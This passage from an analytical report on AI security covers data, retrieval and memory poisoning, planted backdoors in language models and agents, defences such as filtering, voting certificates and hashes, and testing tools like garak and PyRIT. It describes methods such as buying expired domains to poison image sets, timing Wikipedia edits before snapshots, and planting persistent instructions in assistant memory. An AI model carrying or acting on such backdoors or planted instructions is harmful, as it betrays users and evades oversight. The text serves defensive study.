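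Employees of the company that supplies the assistant can attack it more directly, by altering its parameters or training code. One published attack lowers a model's accuracy on chosen categories by manipulating only the random choices made during training, so even inspecting every training example would not reveal it.

There are few documented cases of poisoning outside research. Besides the campaigns against Gmail, Vassilev and colleagues list Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day because of what it had learned from users. They also list an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspected malware, where somebody submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family so that classifiers would mislabel it. All these systems kept learning from the public after release. The company's assistant doesn't, so its correspondents can't poison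 it in this way.

### Stores that no model trains on

The assistant may still depend on text that outsiders can change. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, covers malicious content placed where such a system will index it. For example, an intruder might add a document with false bank details for a supplier. When an employee later asks where to send a payment, the assistant could give the intruder's account number.

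Knowledge base poisoning involves no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues use that name but list the attack under indirect prompt injection, with the attacks on deployed models. It doesn't fit very well there either, because prompt injection depends on the model treating untrusted text as an instruction, and a document with a false account number may contain no instructions. The assistant looks up the answer and repeats it, as the company wanted. The attack most closely resembles DNS cache poisoning.

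OWASP's list defines poisoning more broadly, as manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or "embedding data". Embedding converts text into lists of numbers, which retrieval systems often use to find relevant documents. An earlier version of the entry, *LLM03*, also included embedding, but its title was "Training Data Poisoning". The current title omits the word "training".

Stored memory raises the same question. Many assistants keep notes about a user and read them in later conversations. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attempts to change an agent's behaviour by adding instructions to these notes, or to earlier messages in the same conversation. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) argues that this differs from ordinary prompt injection because it persists. It describes a flaw that researchers at Cisco found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming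 assistant. If a developer downloaded a malicious project and approved the installation of its components, the installation could add hostile instructions to the assistant's memory. These instructions then affected other projects and survived a restart. Anthropic closed this particular route by no longer putting users' memories in the system prompt, the instructions that take the highest priority.

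Companies have tried something similar for advertising. Microsoft (2026) looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the reader's assistant with a request for a summary and an added instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred.

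All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals, and the makers of one tool for doing this sold it as a way to gain visibility. Microsoft still calls the practice poisoning, because an outsider adds "unauthorized instructions" that the assistant then treats as the user's own wishes. Security engineers have long used the same test, which is who had permission to write the entry. The word also has precedent, since security firms already call the manipulation of search results "SEO poisoning".

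Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group poisoning with jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning because they see all of them as attacks in which data compromises a model. They keep the separate names, so they aren't redefining poisoning. But their group includes both attacks that permanently alter a model and attacks whose effects end with the conversation.

### Owners and accidents

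The test of permission gives a different answer for artists. Developers of image generators collect pictures from the web, often without asking, and some artists respond by altering their pictures before publishing them. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes changes that people hardly notice but that can teach a model to confuse one kind of object with another. If a developer trains on the altered picture, this is data poisoning by NIST's definition, because the artist has chosen the training data to make the model worse. The two-level formula also describes this attack.

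A security engineer who asks about access would have trouble finding an intrusion, because the artist was entitled to alter the picture and the developer collected it. Vassilev and colleagues mention such tools only briefly, acknowledging that they exist to help artists protect their copyright and warning that malicious people could use them to attack image datasets on a large scale. Both points are fair, because an illustrator who wants to be left alone and a competitor who wants to spoil a product can use the same software, and the damage to the developer's model is the same in either case.

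Accidents can also corrupt training data without an attacker. Suppose 40 employees report a newsletter they once signed up for as spam because that is quicker than unsubscribing. The filter learns to hide it from everyone, including a colleague who needs it. A rival publisher with 40 stolen accounts could have deliberately caused the same result.

Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from poisoning mainly by intent, because nobody is trying to cause the damage in model collapse. It occurs when developers train each new generative model on the output of earlier ones. The models get worse, rare patterns disappear and the output becomes repetitive. Xie and Hu describe the training data in each round as a mixture, with a share 1 − λ from people and a share λ from models, which has the same form as Huber's contaminated sample. OWASP's list is less strict about intent. Its definition refers to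 manipulated data, but its examples include users who unknowingly enter confidential information and training data that nobody has verified.

Intent is a clear criterion in principle but hard to apply, because a company sees the reports but not the reasons for them. Forty reports within a minute from accounts that had never reported anything before would suggest an attack, but the company would need account records to tell, since the messages and labels could be identical whether or not it was an attack.

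### What depends on the definition

The next table compares five cases under three possible tests for poisoning: whether the act interferes with training, whether someone acted without permission, and whether anyone meant to influence the system.

| Case | Interferes with training? | Without permission? | Deliberate? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports from stolen accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delete the reports and retrain |
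| False bank details in the document store | No | Yes | Yes | Delete the document |
| Advertisement in the assistant's memory | No | Yes | Yes | Delete the memory |
| An artist's altered picture in a training set | Yes | No | Yes | Remove the picture and retrain |
| Honest but mistaken spam reports | Yes | No | No | Correct the reports and retrain |

The best argument for NIST's definition is that the repair depends only on the first test. If the company discovers false reports on Friday, before the weekend retraining, it can simply delete them. By Monday the filter has been trained on them, so deleting them is no longer enough. Retraining a large language model may cost millions of dollars, whereas anyone with access can delete a false document in seconds once they know about it. However, a false document can do harm within minutes of its arrival, and deleting it doesn't undo a payment that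 has already gone out.

Who has to act also depends on the definition. The company doesn't train its assistant, so it can do little about poisoned training data except ask the supplier about its precautions. But the company controls who can add files to its document store. A supplier's promise that its model is "protected against data poisoning" could be true in NIST's sense without covering the document store. Compliance work could have the same gap, because Article 15 of the EU's AI Act uses "data poisoning" for attacks on the training data set.

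Claims about how common poisoning is also depend on the definition. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because an attacker needs some control over training. Microsoft found 50 different prompts for memory poisoning in two months of email traffic, and anyone can install the tools for making them. Both claims can be true because a prompt aimed at an assistant's memory can work without access to training, but a headline that "AI poisoning is spreading" could refer to either kind of attack. Mathematical guarantees are just as easy to misread. A certificate that no 10 altered examples can change a filter's answer covers only the data the filter trained on, so it doesn't protect an assistant that reads a false document afterwards.

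For these reasons, it is clearer to keep "data poisoning" for attacks on training and to call the others "retrieval poisoning" or "memory poisoning". A false entry can still move from one category to another. If the supplier later trains a new model on stored conversations, an advertisement saved in a user's memory may become training data, and deleting the memory will no longer remove its effect.

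## How much data a poisoner must control, and the defences that follow

Researchers and engineers measure a poisoner's budget as a share of the training data, a number of samples, or the money and access required. The same attack can look hopeless by one measure and easy by another. Suppose the company's mail filter learns from 20,000 messages and a large mail provider's filter learns from a billion. The attack on SpamBayes needed 1 percent of the training messages, which would be 200 for the company and 10 million for the provider. The provider is much safer than the company if success depends on the share, but if it depends on the number, 200 messages might be enough against either.

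Neither figure includes the cost of getting the messages labelled. A spammer can get 200 messages labelled as spam almost for free, because employees will report them. But getting 200 labelled as legitimate requires control of employees' accounts, which may cost more than the spammer would earn.

### The price of pictures on the web

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated the price of an attack on image collections. LAION-400M contains only the captions and web addresses of about 400 million pictures, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the websites that host them. Some of those websites have closed and their domain names have expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can put a different picture at the old address, and later downloaders will receive it with the original caption.

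At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for less than $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M or 0.61 percent of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller set of faces. Older sets are generally cheaper to poison because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M, a set of 747 million pictures, was vulnerable on the day it was released because its makers had taken nearly a year to compile it.

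An attack of this kind works only if people still download the pictures. To test whether they do, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although they never served any pictures. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, using captions whose pictures were hosted on domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. By poisoning 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the data, they made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

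The price covers only the domains, not the attacker's time and skill. It is also the price of the cheapest pictures available, whose captions may not suit a particular attack. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already attacked two of the datasets this way. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

To poison training data through Wikipedia, an attacker must time edits carefully. Moderators usually remove vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. A false edit made just before a page is copied stays in the snapshot even if a moderator soon removes it from the live page. The researchers could usually predict when a page would be copied to within about half an hour, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's pages. They based this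 estimate on public records, without making any edits, and expected limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below it.

### A constant number of documents

Experiments on language models had often given the attacker a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. This makes large models look safe, because developers train them on more text, so the attacker must supply more as well. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. An attacker would need about 155,000 documents of ordinary length to supply 0.1 percent of that text.

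Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put a fixed number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500) into the training text of each. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

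The result also held for fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The results are strong for simple backdoors, because the researchers varied the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text separately and repeated each of the main runs three times. They don't establish that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives this further training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened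 a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each into an assistant that could run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived when 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. In the largest model, it worked in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5 percent with another.

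Smaller amounts of poison, tested only with the weaker trigger and on one model each, had much less effect. At 0.1 percent, the backdoor worked on 20 percent of prompts. At 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, it worked on 1.4 percent, although Souly and colleagues had needed only a tenth as many documents. The difference is probably because a backdoor that runs a command after several more stages of training is harder to teach than one that produces gibberish. The experiment can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered, since every model learned from the same amount of text and the two fell together.

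The share does seem to matter for some attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to give models a favourable attitude towards a chosen subject. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which is the same share. A possible explanation is that clean data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to weaken it, whereas many ordinary examples can affect a general attitude. To work out how many poisoned samples are dangerous, a developer therefore has to specify what the attacker wants the model to do.

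### What outsiders can reach in practice

A poisoner who needs only a few samples must still get them into the training data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems at work. Between April and July 2023, participants anonymously answered questions about what people outside their company could access.

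| Part of the system | Outsiders can reach it | Outsiders cannot reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs, by sending queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The most common arrangement, at 32.8 percent, let outsiders send queries and see the answers but nothing else. Another 25.1 percent gave outsiders no access. Only 4.7 percent allowed access to both the training data and the inputs, which a backdoor attack usually requires. The rows add up to less than 100 percent partly because some participants skipped questions.

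A closed training set can still contain public data. Among participants whose training data outsiders couldn't reach, at least 42 percent used some public data, while 47.1 percent used none. For 10 percent, more than three quarters of their training data was public. About half of all participants fine-tuned models from other organisations, and an attacker could have poisoned such a model before it reached them.

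Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six kinds of attack they examined are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume attackers have too much access. They compared their survey participants' answers with earlier reviews of research papers. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed 10 to 30 percent. But 30.3 percent of participants used no public data and another 20.4 percent took less than a tenth of their data from public sources, so an outsider could not have altered even 10 percent of it.

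The gap is probably wider than these figures suggest, because no attacker controls all the public data a company uses. If a company takes half its training data from the web, thousands of website owners each control a tiny part of it. That makes a 20 percent attack implausible, but one attacker might still be able to supply 250 documents.

The survey found a similar mismatch for queries. Most attacks in papers on black-box evasion needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of participants set a limit in that range. Another 36.5 percent allowed no queries, and about 16 percent each allowed fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. This comparison makes the research look less realistic than it is, since an attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that about 29 percent of participants allowed at least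 100 queries.

The participants came mainly from Europe and North America. They described their own systems, and some may not have known every way an outsider could gain access. The survey also predates many of today's AI agents, which read websites and emails from strangers, so outsiders may now be able to reach more systems. The survey is still better evidence about access than the assumptions in most papers, which aren't based on any survey.

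### The defences side by side

Machine-learning researchers mostly defend against poisoning by limiting the effect of bad data on the model, while security engineers try to control who can supply or change the data. Each defence works only if the attacker's control over the data is limited in a particular way.

| Defence | Budget it presupposes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Too few samples to do harm after the filter has removed most of them | The poison looks like ordinary data, or the attacker can send much more of it |
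| Robust training | A share of the data below a set limit | The attacker has a larger share, or honest but unusual data looks like poison |
| Partition and vote | A number of samples, always less than or equal to half the number of models | Each model has too little data to learn the task |
| Exact certification | A number of samples, with limits on how they can change | The model or the attack is more than very small |
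| Access control | A limited number of accounts or permissions | Attackers steal accounts, or anyone may contribute |
| Provenance | No way into the sources that the developer trusts | A trusted source changes hands or passes on bad data |
| Hashes and signatures | Access to the data only after someone has approved it | The data was bad from the start, or honest changes break the match |

### Filtering and robust training

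A filter removes suspicious samples before training. The more samples an attacker can supply, the larger the share of poisoned ones the filter must catch. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter catches 90 percent of poisoned documents, the attacker must supply 2,500. If it catches 99 percent, the attacker must supply 25,000. Filtering can therefore multiply the number of documents needed by 100 without making the attack impossible, which is of little use if the documents cost almost nothing.

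A stricter filter discards more clean data. This may be acceptable for web text, where a developer could discard one document in a hundred and hardly notice. It is riskier for the company's mail filter, because the unusual messages that look suspicious may include the only examples of a new customer's orders. Strictness also has limits, since Draganov and colleagues found that some poisoned data survives filtering even when the defender knows how the attacker made it.

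Robust training keeps suspicious samples but limits their influence, as the median limits the influence of extreme values. For example, the training program might ignore the 2 percent of messages on which the model has the highest loss. This assumes that the attacker controls no more than about 2 percent. If the attacker controls 5 percent, at least 3 percent will still influence the model. The program also won't ignore poison that the model learns easily, because the loss on it soon becomes low.

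Other defences examine the model after training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, note that these methods use full access to the model and a small set of data known to be clean. A defender who has both can look for signs of a backdoor or retrain the model to behave normally. The company could do this with its own mail filter, but not with the supplier's assistant.

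### Certificates by partition and vote

A defender can try to prove that a given amount of poison won't change a model's prediction, without guessing what the poison looks like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives such proofs for changes to the training data, as randomised smoothing does for changes to an input.

Their method divides the training samples into separate parts and trains one model on each. All the models then vote on every new input, and the answer with the most votes wins. A formula assigns each sample to a part using only the sample's own content, so adding or removing one sample never moves any of the others. One added sample therefore affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. The number of additions or removals that the vote can withstand is therefore

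(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2,

rounded down. Suppose 250 models vote on an email, with 170 votes for "order", 50 for "advertisement" and 30 for other categories. The lead is 120, so the answer withstands 60 poisoned samples, or 59 if the rule for breaking ties favours "advertisement". It doesn't matter what the samples contain or how much the attacker knows.

The guarantee covers only 30 samples if the attacker alters existing ones instead of adding new ones. Altering a sample amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one, possibly to a different part, so it can affect two models. Even a unanimous vote among 250 models cannot withstand more than 125 changes.

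In practice, the models rarely agree so clearly on difficult tasks, because each has learned from only a small part of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10. The third column shows how many additions or removals the method could withstand while guaranteeing correct answers for half of the test pictures.

| Data | Models | Changes withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
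|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 pictures) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 pictures) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 raised the highest possible guarantee but lowered the guarantee that held for half of the images. With 1,000 models, the vote was wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack.

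The guarantee is much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With 250 models, this version withstood 124 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and was 90.3 percent accurate. It would suit a company that collects its own pictures and pays outsiders to label them, but not one that takes pictures from the web.

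Voting can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this requires the extra assumption that the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. If a phrase such as "purchase order attached" already fools a filter trained on clean mail, the certificate only guarantees that the phrase will still fool the filter after poisoning.

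*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) connects the number of poisoned samples with their share of the data. If a model needs at least *n* clean samples to learn a task and the developer has *N* samples in total, the developer can train about *N*/*n* models. The number of poisoned samples that the vote withstands grows in proportion to *N*/*n*. If each model needs 1,000 samples, a developer with 50,000 can train 50 models, and the vote withstands up to 25 poisoned samples. With 500,000 samples, there are 500 models and the limit is 250. Both limits are 0.05 percent of the data. According to the conjecture, no other defence could improve on this by more than a constant factor. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by using each sample in more than one model.

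More clean data therefore helps a developer who divides it among many models, although it did not help the single models that Souly and colleagues trained. But dividing it would be very expensive for a large language model. To withstand 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agreed. If 500 models shared 260 billion tokens, each would learn from only about 520 million, and the developer would have to run all of them to answer each question. The models would also rarely write exactly the same sentence, so the developer would need another way to count votes.

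### Exact certification

A voting certificate gives a lower bound on how many poisoned samples an answer can withstand, and the true number may be higher. An answer certified against 60 poisoned samples might withstand 200. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues avoids this underestimate. It also applies to a single model trained in the usual way, so the developer doesn't have to train hundreds.

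So far, the method works only on very small problems, and the largest training set in the tests had 320 examples. In one test, the attacker could change some of the labels on 100 training points. Within an hour, the program could prove it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid upper limit on the damage, but the true worst case might have been milder.

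Exact results like these are useful for checking other certification methods. On the same problems, earlier and faster methods could not guarantee a single correct answer. The exact results show that the models could withstand a few changed labels, so at least some of those failures were due to limits of the methods. They do not give companies a way to certify a modern language model.

### Controlling who supplies the data

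Access control limits who can add to the training data and how much. If the company's filter accepts at most five reports a week from each employee, an attacker who wants 200 false reports in one weekend's training needs 40 accounts. The company can estimate how hard it is to steal 40 accounts much more easily than how many false reports would ruin the filter. But the limit doesn't stop an attack like the one on SpamBayes, because employees honestly report the attacker's spam and none has to send more than five reports.

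For models that learn from the open web, access control offers even less, because anyone can publish a website. Developers can instead record the provenance of their data, meaning where each piece came from and who has handled it. They can then favour sources they trust over anonymous pages. If a source turns out to be bad, the records also show which data to remove before retraining. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an AI agent's security. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, organisations with more mature AI projects tended to use less public data, though the link was weak and the survey doesn't show that security was the reason.

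The attack on LAION-400M exploits trust in web domains that have changed hands. A developer who trusted a museum's website in 2020 may still trust its domain after the museum has closed and somebody else has bought the name.

Cryptographic hashes can stop that attack. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. If the makers of an image set publish a hash for every picture, a downloader can discard any picture that has changed since. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the sets they had studied began to provide hashes. Three sets released later had none. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older sets of faces already had hashes, but for each set only one of the six most popular download programs compared them with the pictures.

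Checking hashes rejects harmless changes along with malicious ones. The researchers compared their 2018 copy of a set of 3.3 million pictures with what was at the same web addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing them. A developer who insisted on matching hashes would lose more than 60 percent of the available pictures. Looser fingerprints that ignore small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match such a fingerprint.

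A digital signature adds proof of who approved a file. The supplier of the company's assistant could sign its finished model, and the company could check that nobody had altered it on the way. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the data was good. If the supplier trained the model on 250 poisoned documents before signing it, the signature would be valid and the model would still contain the backdoor.

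A delay can help where people review changes. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it, it would remove about 90 percent of the bad edits that moderators eventually revert, compared with 50 percent if it held the snapshot for five minutes. An attacker would then need edits that go unnoticed for a day, which is harder but still possible on pages that few people read. This defence doesn't extend to the web as a whole, which has no comparable group of moderators.

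Because developers cannot guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. An employee who carefully checks the assistant's outgoing messages can stop it from sending out the payroll file, whether the attacker planted the backdoor with 250 documents or 250,000.

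## What testing tools assume about the attacker

A company that wants to check its defences will usually start with existing testing software. The software's developers have already decided much of what the simulated attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. Those decisions amount to a threat model, even if the documentation never uses the term. For example, a program that sends a fixed prompt to a chatbot five times simulates an attacker who stops after five tries and learns nothing from them.

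### Offensive security suites

Metasploit is an open-source collection of programs for breaking into computers. The tester enters a machine's address and picks an exploit, code that takes advantage of one particular flaw, and a payload, the code to run if the exploit works. Success usually gives the tester a session, meaning remote control of the machine. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents as attackers, points out that Metasploit comes with exploits for many common vulnerabilities. The attacker it simulates needs to know what software a machine runs but doesn't have to discover new flaws.

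If no exploit works, the tester has learned only that those exploits failed against that machine on that day. The machine may have a flaw that nobody has written an exploit for, or the tester may have chosen the wrong settings.

Caldera, a tool from MITRE, usually starts at a later stage of an attack. The tester installs a small program on one of the organisation's computers, which gives the simulated attacker a foothold from the start, much like a leg-up in a bank's red team test. The tester also chooses an attacker profile, which is a list of actions such as collecting passwords or copying files. The program tries these actions and Caldera logs which ones worked. If the actions fail or the defenders quickly notice them, the organisation has some evidence that it can contain an intruder who behaves like the profile, but no evidence about how hard it is to get in.

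A red team may use both tools, but running the software alone is not a red team exercise, because neither tool tests for attacks such as phoning the help desk to ask for a new password.

### Robustness libraries and leaderboards

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a programming library that IBM started and later donated to the Linux Foundation. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists four threats the library covers: evasion, poisoning, extraction (stealing a model through queries) and inference (attacks on the privacy of the training data). According to its documentation, ART works with images, tables, audio and video. For an evasion test, the tester supplies a trained model, some inputs and the settings for an attack. The library produces altered inputs, and the tester measures how many the model gets wrong.

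The tester chooses most of the threat model, and can give the attack all of the model's parameters or only its answers, and allow it 10 steps or 10,000. The statement "we tested the model with ART" therefore doesn't identify an attacker. Raff and colleagues suggest choosing one by combining three kinds of attack (poisoning, evasion, and theft of the model or its data) with white-box, grey-box and black-box knowledge. They sort the nine combinations into realistic, unrealistic, impractical, and solvable with existing techniques. A company that does this first can focus its testing on the realistic combinations.

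Two testers can also get different results from what is supposedly the same attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that many robustness tests use mismatched models, unverified code and uneven amounts of computation, which can create a false sense of security. The age of a library matters too. According to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, the latest version of ART in June 2026 was 1.20.1, from July 2025. A model that resists every attack in that version has not been tested against later attacks unless the tester added them.

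AutoAttack leaves the tester much less to decide. It runs four attacks on an image classifier in a fixed order. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and one works without gradients. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the model still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. If the four attacks cause errors on 300, 40, 8 and 2 of them in turn, 550 remain correct, so the robust accuracy is 55 percent.

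*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack to rank models. It assumes a white-box attacker with a fixed limit on pixel changes, and its developers run the tests themselves rather than rely on figures from each model's developers. They exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that answer partly at random, and models that run a search each time they classify a picture, because such features often obfuscate gradients. This rule also excludes randomised smoothing, although Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can support valid certificates. A good defence may therefore be missing from the ranking because AutoAttack cannot measure it reliably.

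A high score means the model withstood four particular attacks that could make only small changes to the input. The true robust accuracy may be lower, so the ranking also lists the lowest figure anyone has found with any attack. For the top model in an early version of the ranking, an extra attack reduced the score only from 66.58 to 66.56 percent. This is mildly reassuring, but the extra attack was also general-purpose, and one designed for that model might have reduced the score further.

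RobustBench welcomes results from adaptive attacks for this reason, but says that nobody can standardise them. AutoAttack has changed little. In September 2025, ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, listed the last change to AutoAttack's code as May 2024. A fixed attack makes scores from different years easy to compare, but it also gives developers a fixed target, and some may end up with defences that resist AutoAttack but few other attacks.

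### Probes for language models

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, is a free tool with more than 190 probes, which are sets of prompts designed to make a model fail in a particular way. The tester connects garak to a model, chooses some or all of the probes, and waits for the results. A detector checks each response for the failure that the probe targets. Garak reports how many responses were acceptable, such as 840 out of 840, and marks the result as a failure if any response was unacceptable.

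In December 2024, NVIDIA described garak as a check on whether "an LLM" could be made to fail. The documentation for version 0.18.0, current in December 2026, instead refers to an "LLM-backed application" and covers anything from a bare model to a product with filters and tools. Garak's default number of responses per prompt has also fallen from ten to five. If a prompt produces a bad answer 5 percent of the time and the answers are independent, ten responses have a 40 percent chance of revealing the problem and five have a 23 percent chance, so an unchanged model could fail an old scan and pass a new one.

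A model can also pass a test because it isn't capable enough to understand the attack. Some probes disguise an instruction in an encoding that people can't easily read. In one of NVIDIA's examples, ChatGPT was much more vulnerable to these probes than an older and weaker model. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a small model may not understand the encoding, in which case testing it this way is probably a waste of time. A buyer couldn't use its good score to judge how it responds to instructions it can read.

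garak includes some probes that adapt to a model's answers, but many language-model tests use a fixed list. *AutoDojo* (2026) took five defences against prompt injection that had kept the success rate of a fixed attack close to zero. Adaptive attacks regained success against four of them. The exception was Progent, which restricts what an AI agent can do with its tools.

Microsoft's *PyRIT* is better suited to adaptive attacks. The tester sets a goal and chooses a target, which can be a model or a complete web application that PyRIT operates through an automated browser. An attacker model can revise its messages repeatedly, or a person can do the same through a graphical interface. PyRIT stores the conversations and scores the answers. If no attack succeeds, the tester knows only that the attacker they chose failed within the number of messages they allowed.

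The number of rounds a test gives the attacker can change the result. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested language models in 21 scenarios, with the same attackers and scoring throughout. When only the attacker's first message counted, between 0 and 1 percent of attacks succeeded. With 15 rounds, between 8.3 and 19.0 percent did. The models under attack had no memory of earlier rounds, so a product that notices repeated attempts might do better. The choice of attacker also mattered, since three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

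According to *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0.0 of PyRIT came out in July 2026, and the current version in early December was 1.2.1. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined how well PyRIT handles threats to AI agents, such as memory poisoning, but it did so in June, before version 1.0.0, so its findings may be out of date. Version 1.0.0 also added techniques from garak, so a product that passes both tools may have been tested with some of the same attacks twice.

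HarmBench is a benchmark that compares automated attacks on language models using a set of harmful requests, a range of attack methods and a standard judge. Its first large comparison covered 18 methods and 33 models and defences. Some methods need the model's parameters, while others only send prompts, so a single HarmBench score can refer to very different attackers. A low attack success rate means that the model seldom produced the requested harmful material under those attacks. It is weak evidence about whether an email assistant would obey a hidden instruction to forward an invoice, because that request is not harmful in itself.

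*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) similarly recommends that testers probe a bank's chatbot with questions about banking. It also warns that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible, so testers should repeat the run several times.

### The tools side by side

The table shows the attacker that each tool simulates in ordinary use. A skilled tester can change many of these settings.

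| Tool | Attacker knowledge | Access | Budget | Target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | Which software a machine runs | A network connection to the machine | Existing exploits and the tester's time | An organisation's computers | Control of a machine, or a failed attempt |
| Caldera | Whatever the program finds as it goes | A foothold on one computer | The actions in the chosen profile | An organisation's computers and defenders | A log of which actions worked |
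| ART | Anything from full parameters to answers only | Inputs or training data | Set by the tester | A model | Altered data, and the model's accuracy on it |
| AutoAttack, as used by RobustBench | The whole model | The pixels of each test picture | Four attacks within a fixed limit | An image classifier | Robust accuracy (an upper bound) |
| garak | Usually nothing about the model's internals | Prompts | Mostly a set number of prompts and responses | A model or an application | The number of acceptable responses for each probe |
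| PyRIT | Whatever the tester tells the attacker | A conversation, or an application's normal inputs | Set by the tester | A model or an application | Conversations and scores |
| HarmBench | Depends on the attack method | Prompts | Depends on the attack method | A model and its defences | Attack success rate |

Of the tools in the table, only Metasploit and Caldera are designed to attack an organisation's computers, and only ART is designed to poison training data. A company could run every tool except ART and still not know how its model would respond to false training examples.

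### AI agents as adaptive attackers

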